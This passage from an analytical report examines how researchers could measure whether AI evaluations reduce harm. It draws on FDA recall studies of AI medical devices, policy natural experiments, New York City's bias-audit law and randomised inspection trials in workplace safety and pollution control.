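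None of these numbers measures harm. Face analysis is more dangerous in tasks such as matching a suspect's photograph to a database, where an error can lead police to the wrong person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 programs could tell whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. A company could have fixed all its errors in guessing gender and still had this problem.

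The audit may also have reduced harm in a way that error rates don't measure. Civil rights groups and US legislators cited Gender Shades in letters and campaigns against police use of the technology. In June 2020, IBM left the market, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to police. The nationwide protests over racial justice that month are an obvious alternative explanation, especially as all three companies acted and the first audit had named only two of them. But a study comparing error rates in 2021 would have had no IBM product to test, and dropping IBM from the sample would have left out the largest response of the three.

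### Medical devices with and without clinical evidence

AI medical devices offer a much larger sample. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared nearly all of those on sale in the United States through its 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The pathway doesn't require tests on patients, so some devices have clinical evidence and others have none. Because all of them passed the FDA's review, researchers can compare more evaluated devices with less evaluated ones, but can't compare either group with devices the FDA never reviewed.

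*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to FDA recall records. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024. In the table, an odds ratio compares the odds that a device was ever recalled, and a hazard ratio compares how quickly recalls occurred. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals for Lee and colleagues and 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian equivalent, for Ren and colleagues.

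| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices recalled | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
| What counted as evidence | Validation on past data or in a prospective trial | A clinical performance study |
| Association with weaker evidence | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) for no reported validation | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) for missing information about a study |
| Strongest association with another feature of the product or its maker | Odds ratio 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6) for publicly traded companies | Hazard ratio 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66) for devices that combine software with hardware |

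The 60 devices in the earlier study had 182 recall events, 79 of them (43%) within a year of authorisation. That percentage is misleading on its own, because a device authorised in 2024 could only have had an early recall. But recalls were still concentrated early when Lee and colleagues allowed for different lengths of follow-up. They estimated that about 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year, another 3.1% in the next two years and another 1.7% in the two after that.

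The two studies have similar raw data, although they seem to disagree about the importance of evidence. In the later study, manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information. Most of the roughly threefold difference between devices with and without a study disappeared once the model adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical device that combined hardware with software and had caused no reported problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 3.7% with a study (1.2 to 12.7), 4.9% without one (1.6 to 16.8) and 5.4% if the information was missing (1.6 to 19.2).

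Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information is associated with a higher risk of recall. They used a low threshold for this conclusion, an 80% probability that the hazard ratio exceeded 1, and the 95% interval includes a reduction in risk. With 43 recalled devices and more than 30 candidate variables, the estimate could hardly have been precise.

The two studies also don't confirm each other as strongly as two separate samples would, because both start from the same FDA list and cover many of the same devices. *PROACTIVE-AI* (2026), a tool that predicts recalls, can't count as a replication because it uses the dataset that Lee and colleagues compiled. Its most useful predictor was the number of patients in a device's clinical trials, which the paper nonetheless presents as agreement between two independent methods.

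A device could also count as "evaluated" in these studies with little evidence behind it. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the later study's data, reports that only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study had published details of the study's design. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 authorised devices for clinical effectiveness. The recall studies therefore mostly compare devices that have little evidence with devices that have none, and a thorough evaluation might have a much larger effect than either study could detect.

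### Devices that get tested may differ in other ways

Tinglong Dai, senior author on the earlier study, told MedTech Dive that clinical testing is "not required, and so people don't do it", and called the lack of it one of the most important drivers of recalls. But if testing is voluntary, the companies that choose it probably differ from those that don't. They may be more careful in general, in which case their devices would have had fewer recalls even without the tests.

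The kind of device can have the same effect. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of devices combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. Suppose there are 500 devices of each kind, with recall rates of 12% and 2%, and testing changes neither rate. If companies test 400 of the software-only devices and 100 of the others, they will recall 20 of the 500 tested devices (4%) and 50 of the 500 untested ones (10%). Untested devices will then appear two and a half times as risky even though testing had no effect.

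Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before or after the start of 2020, but not for hardware. We can work out how unevenly hardware would have to be spread to explain their result. If a hidden factor makes recall r times as likely and is p times as common among untested devices as among tested ones, the largest false risk ratio it can produce by itself is

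r × p ÷ (r + p − 1)

Recalls are rare, so the odds ratio of 2.8 is close to a risk ratio. If r is 5.8, the raw ratio for hardware in the later study, p would have to be about 4.5 to explain the whole association, but only about 1.8 to bring the lower end of the confidence interval down to 1. Hardware alone probably doesn't explain everything that Lee and colleagues found, but it could easily explain enough to leave the rest uncertain.

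Selection can also hide a benefit of testing, because regulators tend to ask for more evidence about devices that could do more damage, so the tested group may contain the riskier products. In the later study, devices that weren't eligible for review by an accredited outside body, and so had to go to the FDA itself, had a hazard ratio of 1.67 (0.86 to 5.05). Ren and colleagues attribute this to the devices' greater inherent risk. If such devices also have more clinical studies, a comparison that ignores risk class makes testing look less useful than it is.

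Adjusting for more variables doesn't always help. The later study also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after a device went on sale. If clinical testing prevents recalls by preventing such problems, then comparing only devices with the same problems removes the benefit the researchers want to measure. Some of these reports were field safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective actions, so they are close to being recalls. The true association could therefore be larger than 1.39, though the raw threefold difference probably overstates it.

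Researchers can check whether testing explains the difference by looking at failures that it could not have prevented. Testing an algorithm on patients' scans may reveal that it misses tumours, but it will rarely reveal a loose part. Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 14 to physical hazards. If untested devices were recalled more often than tested ones for diagnostic or measurement errors only, that would suggest that testing works. If recalls for physical hazards were higher by as much, the likelier explanation would be that the makers of untested devices are less careful about everything. Fourteen recalls are too few for a firm answer, but the same check could be run on a larger set of devices.

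### Large companies may find and report more faults

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the earlier study but accounted for 92% of recalls and 99% of recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that these companies tend to sell more, and faults are more likely to be found in widely used devices.

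Suppose two devices each give one dangerous reading per 10,000 scans. Hospitals use the first for 100,000 scans a year and the second for 1,000. The first will produce about ten dangerous readings a year, and somebody will almost certainly notice. The second has less than a 10% chance of producing one in a year. The first manufacturer will probably have to recall its device and the second probably won't, although the devices are equally dangerous per scan.

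Large companies may also have more staff to investigate complaints and more to lose by concealing a fault. These differences affect the estimate for clinical validation too, because manufacturers differ in how much they test. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies lacked validation, compared with 78% from established public companies and 97% from smaller public ones. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of manufacturer, but that can't correct for differences in use between products from similar companies, which would require the number of scans or patients for each device.

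### A recall is a failure and also a remedy

When a manufacturer recalls a device, something has gone wrong, but patients are safer than if it had done nothing. The rate of recalls depends on how many devices are faulty, how many of the faults someone finds, and how often the manufacturer then acts:

recall rate = share of devices with a fault × share of faults found × share of found faults that lead to a recall

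A good evaluation regime should reduce the number of products with serious faults, and if it includes monitoring after release, it should also raise the share of those products that are recalled. Suppose 10 of 100 evaluated devices have a serious fault and their makers recall 8 of those 10, while 20 of 100 unevaluated devices have one and their makers recall 4 of those 20. The evaluated group has twice the recall rate (8% against 4%), but only 2 faulty devices stay in use, compared with 16 in the other group. A researcher who treated recalls as harm would wrongly conclude that evaluation had increased harm.

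An early recall is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that testing before release missed an obvious fault or that monitoring after release worked quickly. To tell which, researchers need to know when the fault first affected a patient. They also need to know when the danger ended, since a recall can start before hospitals have stopped using the device or anyone has repaired it. When the earlier study closed, 108 of its 182 recalls were still unresolved, and 20 had been open for more than three years.

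Lee and colleagues left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. A company that can fix its algorithm with an update may therefore have no recalls on record, unlike one that has to replace a part. This could partly explain why software-only devices appear so much safer. The problem would be worse for chatbots, because developers can change a model on their own servers without telling anyone.

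Recalls are still worth recording, but as responses to faults rather than measures of harm. To measure harm, researchers could count missed diagnoses, wrong treatments and injuries per 10,000 patients, and report separately how long products with each dangerous fault remained in use.

### A checklist for choosing comparison products

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether companion chatbots that have had an outside self-harm audit cause fewer injuries than those that haven't. The following steps would avoid most of the problems above.

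1. Find out why each chatbot was audited. If companies ordered audits after a scandal, the audited chatbots were probably worse to begin with. If a legal threshold or starting date decided, a natural experiment will usually give a better answer than matching products.
2. Choose both groups from a list of products that predates the audits, and keep those that later leave the market.
3. Give both groups the same test before the audits and again afterwards, with new prompts each time. Include some harms that the auditors did not examine, such as advice about eating disorders.
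4. Match chatbots on purpose, release date and earlier performance, and on the age and vulnerability of their users. An app for lonely teenagers is a poor comparison for an office assistant.
5. Check whether any audited app runs on the same underlying model as an unaudited one, since a repair to the model would reach both.
6. Record monthly users and conversations for each product, as well as company size, complaint-handling staff and any legal duty to report incidents.
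7. Adjust only for characteristics that were fixed before the audit. Complaints, press coverage and safety updates that came later may be part of its effect.
8. Count injuries from a source that the companies don't control, such as hospital records. Log withdrawals and repairs separately, with the date when each problem began and ended.
9. Add an outcome that a self-harm audit shouldn't affect, such as billing disputes per user. If audited companies do better on that too, good management may explain some of the difference in injuries.
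10. Ask whether the unaudited companies read the audits and changed their own products, which would make the audits' effect look smaller.
11. Calculate how strong an unmeasured difference between the groups would have to be to explain the result, and compare it with the strongest difference that was measured.

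## Using new laws and policies as natural experiments

Companies that volunteer for testing usually differ from those that don't. When a law specifies which companies must be tested and from what date, they have less control over whether and when this happens. A researcher can then use the starting date or the legal cut-off as a partial substitute for random assignment. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the comparison comes from events they didn't arrange.

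### Three designs

In an interrupted time series, a researcher tracks one place or product for a long time before and after a rule begins. The researcher fits a trend to the earlier period, extends it past the starting date and compares it with what happened. Suppose a state records 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 chatbot-related injuries in six successive quarters, then 18, 20 and 22 in the three quarters after a law takes effect. The average has risen from 15 to 20, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the law increased injuries. But extending the earlier trend gives 22, 24 and 26, so there were four fewer injuries each quarter than expected.

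This design assumes that the old trend would have continued without the law. To check how well past trends predict, the researcher can pretend the law began on earlier dates when nothing changed. If a third of those dates also show an "effect" of four injuries, the real result is within the method's normal error. The check can't rule out that another event in the same month as the law, such as the release of a new model, caused the change.

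A difference in differences, the calculation used earlier for the companies in Gender Shades, also works for places with and without a law. Suppose injuries fall from 50 to 45 in a state with a new law and rise from 40 to 44 in a state without one:

effect = (45 − 50) − (44 − 40) = −9

This comparison assumes that both states would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers check this by looking at several earlier periods, when the gap between the states should have stayed about the same. If only one state has the law, they can also repeat the analysis for each of the other states as if it had passed the law. If the state with the law shows the largest fall among 20 states, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Collecting more data on each state cannot lower that probability.

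A regression discontinuity design compares companies just above a legal threshold with companies just below it. If a law covers developers with revenue above $500 million, one that earns $510 million should be much like one that earns $490 million, except that it has to comply. The comparison works only if companies can't choose their side of the threshold and no other rule changes there. If many companies report $495 million and hardly any report $505 million, some have probably arranged to stay under. Researchers should also check that incident rates didn't already jump at the threshold before the law. The result applies only to companies near the threshold, which may have little in common with the largest developers.

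### Seventeen events in the history of autonomous vehicles

Abraham and colleagues, who compared media reports of vehicle incidents with California's collision records, also examined whether 17 events affected those reports: eight regulatory actions, three fatal crashes, three company decisions and three new deployments. For each event, they compared the average level of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in the six months before and after. They did not project the earlier trend forward or use a comparison group, so their analysis is weaker than any of the three designs.

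Seventeen tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm even if no event had any effect. The researchers therefore corrected for the number of tests, and none of the 17 results was then significant. Every adjusted p-value is 0.705 for the seven events they print. The directions of the changes look random too. The researchers expected eight events to reduce incidents, but incidents fell after three, rose after four and stayed level after one. Incidents rose after three of the nine events they expected to raise them.

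Abraham and colleagues call the null result informative because companies in this industry react to accidents very fast. Uber stopped its road tests within nine days of killing a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, so the six months after the crash include both the shock and the response. But this also means that the effects of the two can't be separated in the data. The crash and the suspension happened in the same month and have the same estimated effect, a drop of 0.68 standard deviations.

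A simpler explanation is that there were too few incidents to detect an effect. The database recorded about 0.6 vehicle incidents a month, or roughly four in six months. If a new rule had ended such incidents completely, there would have been four before it and none after. But if the rule had done nothing, all four would have fallen on the same side of the date one time in eight. Even a perfect rule would therefore not have produced a statistically significant result at the usual threshold, let alone after correction for 17 comparisons.

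The same kind of analysis can succeed with better records. The researchers used an algorithm that searches for sudden changes to analyze Cruise's collisions in California's mandatory reports, and it dated a change to within three months of the company's suspension in October 2023. But taking every car off the road is the easiest kind of intervention to detect. A testing rule that made each car 20% safer would be much harder to detect, even in the state's records.

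### Deepfake policies before and after

The paper's deepfake analysis produced some significant results and a conclusion about which policies work. It covers 22 events between 2019 and 2025, including state laws, platform rules and international agreements. It measures "excess risk", a score that rises when the AIID has more deepfake incidents than a model predicts from the popularity of deepfake software and of web searches for "deepfake". For the six events that the paper reports in detail, the table gives the change in the average score, in standard deviations, from the three months before the event to the three months after.

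| Event | Date | Change in score | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | September 2019 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge | December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California deepfake laws take effect | January 2020 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update | August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
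| EU AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that TikTok's rule reduced the risk because a platform can control what its users post, while broad frameworks failed because they can't reach anonymous users around the world. This explanation is plausible, but they describe their comparison as showing only that risk changed around the time of an event, and the data are too limited to support a stronger conclusion.

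Deepfake incidents averaged 0.2 a month in the database up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month from then until February 2022. A typical three-month window therefore held about one incident, and over the longer run the raw count went up after TikTok's rule. The score can fall anyway because it depends on the ratio of observed to predicted incidents:

excess risk = log(observed incidents ÷ predicted incidents)

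With so few incidents, one news story can change the score a lot. Suppose the model predicts 0.3 incidents in a month. One incident gives a score of 1.2 before standardising, which is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by 0.3. A month with no incidents would require the logarithm of zero, which doesn't exist, so the analyst has to replace the zero with a small number. Using 0.1 gives a score of −1.1, and using 0.01 gives −3.4. A drop measured over a few months, most of them without incidents, therefore depends heavily on which number the analyst chooses.

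The result for Facebook is another reason for doubt. After its challenge, a contest to build better deepfake detectors, the score rose by almost exactly as much as it later fell after TikTok's rule. The researchers suggest that the challenge led people to discover more deepfakes. But the score was low in late 2019, close to average in the first half of 2020 and low again that autumn, so the two "effects" may be a single small rise and its reversal. In a finer division of the series, the second low period, which the researchers label "COVID-era suppression", begins in July 2020, a month before TikTok acted.

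Other results in the same paper don't fit well with the contrast between platforms and governments. When the researchers grouped events into waves, an early wave that included Facebook's ban on deepfakes came before a significant rise of 1.00 standard deviations. A wave of platform labelling rules in 2024 came before a fall of only 0.16 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.378).

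The lack of change after the broad frameworks is also unsurprising. The Bletchley Declaration, a statement by governments at a summit, placed no obligations on companies. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its first duties applied only months later. The declaration also came two days after a US executive order and a code of conduct from the G7 countries, so no analysis of monthly data could separate the effects of the three.

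Counts based on media reports aren't enough to show that platform rules work and laws don't. To test TikTok's rule properly, a researcher would need random samples of videos from TikTok and from a platform that didn't change its policy, collected for about a year before and after August 2020. The researcher could then compare how much the share of harmful deepfakes changed on each platform, using a difference-in-differences analysis.

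### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on mandatory AI evaluation. It prohibits employers in the city from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. A researcher could in principle compare hiring in New York with hiring in other large cities before and after that date.

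The audits measure an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio well below 0.8 and keep using the tool.

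Few employers published anything. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found public results from five companies by September 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for evidence of compliance by 391 employers about five months after enforcement began, and found audits from 18 (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) put the number of companies with audits at about 25 in September 2024. The fullest search, for *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), took hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports from 31 organisations by November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits and covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

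The 18 out of 391 employers could represent a compliance rate anywhere from 5%, if all 391 used tools that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 18 did. The rate is uncertain because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers can therefore run identical software when only one of them needs an audit. When nobody outside the company can tell whether the law applies, a missing audit is not evidence of a breach. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

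Some employers also left the regulated group. Lawyers told Fleischer-Black that clients had dropped their audits after the city changed a definition in its final rules of April 2023, and Columbia News Service reported that some employers had stopped using the tools. Publishing an audit is also risky because a bad ratio could help an applicant sue, so the employers that published audits are probably the ones with the most reassuring results.

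Low compliance makes it hard to estimate the effect of audits from the effect of a law requiring them. Suppose that audits reduce racial gaps in hiring by 20% at the employers that have them, but only 5% of covered employers have them. The average gap across all covered employers then falls by 1%, which no study would detect. A researcher could try to estimate the effect of an audit by dividing the law's effect by the share of employers that it caused to have one. If the law's estimated effect were −1%, with a confidence interval from −5% to +3%, dividing by 0.05 would give −20%, with an interval from −100% to +60%. That interval includes both eliminating the gap and making it much worse.

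The division also requires a compliance rate, which nobody has, and it is valid only if the law changes hiring solely through audits. An employer that abandons its tool and goes back to human screening breaks that condition, because any resulting benefit or harm to its applicants does not come from an audit.

The published ratios can't be used to measure discrimination either. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and 50% of the most selected group. The audit reports a ratio of 0.8, but leaves out 50 applicants whose group is unknown. If all 50 belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them, that group's rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio would be 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Under the extreme assumption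 that all the applicants of unknown group belonged to one group, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

A few audits used test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one of those drew the applicants' scores from a random number generator.

It is also hard to follow the same tools over time. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024, and some successors seemed to use data from the same period as the first report. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Most reports gave no version number for the tool, so a better ratio could come from a repaired tool, a different tool or different applicants. The audits began with the law, so they provide no measurement from before it.

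In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city had found one problem in 32 published audits, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The city acts mainly on complaints, but three quarters of the test calls made by the Comptroller's staff went to the wrong place. The lack of known complaints by 2024 is therefore very weak evidence of how employers were behaving.

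Local Law 144 is good evidence that a duty to audit leads to few audits if employers can decide whether it applies and nobody checks. It provides almost no evidence about whether audits reduce discrimination, because there were so few of them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. (Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.) If enforcement tightens, researchers could compare hiring under the same law before and after the change. They would need to measure hiring gaps beforehand, for example by sending matched fictitious applications to employers in New York and elsewhere.

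### What the coming laws offer

The European Union gained powers to enforce its duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after the duties began. OpenAI was also tightening its controls that month, after the Hugging Face break-in, which makes it harder to use the delay to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of penalties. Researchers using an interrupted time series would mistake the effects of OpenAI's changes for effects of EU enforcement.

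New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, but California's similar law, SB 53, has covered most of the same developers since January 2026. A study of the RAISE Act would therefore measure what a second set of rules adds to the first. Finding almost no added effect would not show that either law was useless.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. For developers that already publish safety policies and report incidents under the other two laws, the main change would be that an outsider checks their work, so studying the Illinois requirement would come closer to isolating the effect of evaluation.

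All of these laws single out the largest models or companies. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, and reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In theory each threshold allows a regression discontinuity, but hardly any developers are near it. Suppose three companies are just above the revenue threshold and three just below, and all three above have lower harm rates than all three below. Chance alone would produce a split that clean, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. With four companies on each side, the probability falls to about one in 35, so a significant result requires at least four on each side and a perfect split.

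Another weakness of a threshold based on computing power is that developers choose the size of their training runs and can stop just below it. More models probably fall near the EU's lower threshold, but one developer may own several of them and manage their risks in the same way, in which case they don't count as separate companies.

When a developer sells one model everywhere, a new release reaches every state on the same day, so a difference-in-differences comparison between two states cancels out its effects. This makes the comparison attractive, but it also means the comparison misses any repair to the model that the developer ships everywhere. The design works better for responses that stay within one state, such as an age check, a link to a local crisis service or an employer's decision to stop using a tool.

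Early compliance makes it hard to tell when a law's effects began. Analysts usually end the baseline before the law was announced, and either leave out the months between its announcement and the date it took effect or analyse them separately. When several models come out in those months, analysts can also report harm for each model version, so that a fall in harm within one version isn't confused with users moving to another.

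Laws that cover many companies and local decisions probably offer the best natural experiments. California's Adam's Law on companion chatbots applies from July 2027 to a market with more than 100 apps. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply to stand-alone uses such as hiring from December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from August 2028, so for eight months they cover only the first group.

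Even with many companies, the effect may not show up in a general measure of harm. Suppose a state has 10,000 hospital admissions for self-harm a year, chatbots contribute to 1% of them, and a law prevents a quarter of those. The law would prevent 25 admissions a year, but the annual total varies by about 100 by chance alone. If hospitals asked every self-harm patient about chatbot use, the researcher could look for a fall from 100 to 75 in admissions involving chatbots. Confirming that fall would still take data from several years or several states, but it would be possible. Hospitals in both the state with the law and the comparison states would have to start asking well before the law takes effect.

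Most baselines can't be recovered afterwards. The table lists the most useful comparison for each date and the data that it needs.

| Date | Change | Comparison | Data to collect beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 (past) | EU can enforce duties on general-purpose models | The same duties with and without penalties | Archived safety policies and model reports since August 2025; platform records that already exist |
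| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | A second set of rules against California's alone | By December 2026: each developer's revenue and largest training run; its repair times and misuse rates for 2026 |
| July 2027 | California's Adam's Law | California against states without a similar duty | A list of apps, including those that later leave; scores on a private self-harm test; admissions by age and state, with chatbot use recorded |
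| December 2027 and August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk systems | Uses covered early against uses covered later | At least a year of errors, complaints and injuries per use, for both groups |
| 2028 | Illinois audits | Audited developers against others, before and after | By the end of 2027: the same outside test for every developer; a log of findings and repairs; monthly harm and exposure |

Researchers should also publish their choice of outcome, comparison group and time window before each event's date. If they can choose between three-month and six-month windows, and among 22 events, after seeing the data, they will usually find an apparent effect, whether or not it is real.

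The lists of companies matter as much as the measurements. Local Law 144 would have been far easier to study if the city had recorded in early 2023 which employers used hiring tools, including those that thought the law did not apply to them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audit reports, including old ones. The reports would follow a standard format that gives the tool's version number, its date of first use and the period the data cover.

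One possible baseline for the EU's high-risk rules already exists, but it is a poor one. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) searched reports of 480 incidents in the AIID for keywords suggesting that companies had met various duties. In 77.1% of cases, they found no evidence of the post-release monitoring that the EU will require. This is not a rate of law-breaking, because the duties had not yet taken effect. Journalists writing about an accident also have little reason to mention a company's monitoring system. If the figure fell after 2027, companies might be monitoring more, or newspapers might be reporting it more.

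The study's most striking result has a similar weakness. Companies seemed to meet the monitoring duty at least partly in 87.5% of the 24 incidents they detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders found. But Mumtaz and colleagues used how an incident was discovered as one sign of monitoring, so a company that found its own incident was already close to counting as compliant. Researchers could get a sounder baseline by asking a fixed sample of providers for their monitoring records in 2027, and again after the rules begin.

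## Randomising who is evaluated, and when

If a lottery decides which companies are evaluated, careful companies are as likely to be chosen as careless ones. Regulators of workplace safety and factory pollution have used such lotteries, with results ranging from a clear benefit to almost none. Those trials are the best available guide to designing a similar one for AI.

### Random safety inspections

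From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace-safety regulator randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 eligible firms that the regulator didn't pick. Each control firm was in the same industry and region as an inspected one and had a similar number of employees.

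The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs, according to Levine's (2012) testimony to a US congressional subcommittee. Both differences were statistically significant, and there was evidence that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections caused firms to close or cut jobs. Their estimate for sales was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 8.4% lower to 8.8% higher.

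This study measured the effect of the whole test-treatment chain, from inspection to injuries. It can't show how much of any effect came from inspectors finding hazards, explaining rules or just making managers think about safety. It also leaves out the effect of anticipating an inspection, because uninspected firms knew they might be next, and any precautions firms took for that reason reduced injuries in both groups.

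Without the lottery, the inspections could have looked useless or even harmful. Levine points out that regulators often inspect after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. Voluntary schemes create the opposite bias. One federal programme admits only employers whose injury rates are below their industry's average, so its members would look safe even if the programme did nothing. A voluntary AI safety certificate that required a clean incident record would create the same bias.

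The same researchers later studied a larger lottery run by the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, in a programme for sites with injury rates two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the study, reports that being randomly placed on the inspection list reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

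That 3% is the effect of being assigned an inspection, and the effect of being inspected should be larger. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces on the list, and they visited 24% of the controls within the next three years. Dividing 3% by 0.80 gives the foundation's figure of about 4% for inspected workplaces. Dividing by the 56-percentage-point difference in inspection rates gives about 5%, though this is rough because most of the controls' inspections came later.

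*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates a larger effect for the same programme, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. This estimate may be higher partly because it adjusts more fully for inspections of the control group. The researchers registered the analysis plan for the lower figures in advance, which left them less room to pick a favourable method. Both effects are modest, so an AI trial should be large enough to detect an effect of that size.

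### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many highly polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. The factory normally chooses and pays its auditor, just as an AI company may choose and pay an outside tester. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors under-reported pollution. The auditors reported 7% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, as above the legal limit, while independent engineers found 59% above it at the same factories. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was often less than the cost of taking the samples.

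The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a different auditing arrangement that lasted two years. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, and in the second year the more accurate auditors earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for factories in both groups and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty control factories account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

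The trial changed the evaluators' incentives and followed the effect from the second step of the chain (the result) to the fourth (the response). Emissions are closer to harm than an audit score is, but they are still a proxy for damage to people's health. The dirtiest factories seem to have cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, so a study that counted only passes and failures would have missed most of the improvement.

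A study based on the auditors' own reports would have done even worse. Over the two years, reported pollution was 0.10 standard deviations higher in the reformed group, because its auditors had stopped hiding it. Likewise, an AI evaluation regime that made testers more honest could produce more alarming reports even as products became safer.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. One hint that pay mattered is that reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy.

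### More inspections with little effect

More evaluation doesn't always help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) ran another experiment with an Indian environmental regulator, which doubled its inspections of a random group of factories and timed the extra visits at random. Compliance at these factories rose only slightly, although, according to an earlier version of the paper, they were more than twice as likely as the controls to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards.

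The chain therefore worked up to the result, but the steps after it mostly failed. The policy would have looked successful to anyone who counted only inspections or citations.

Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it visited half of the factories less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. A trial that adds AI evaluations at random could therefore understate what well-targeted evaluations would achieve.

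### What an AI lottery could assign

There are too few frontier developers for random assignment to create similar groups. But many more companies deploy those developers' models in their own products, for example as customer-service agents that can issue refunds. These deployers choose an agent's instructions, tools and access to accounts, so an evaluation of the finished product can find faults that the developer's tests could not.

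| What the lottery decides | Comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The required evaluation alone, or with two extra weeks of independent testing | Deployers may buy extra tests themselves |
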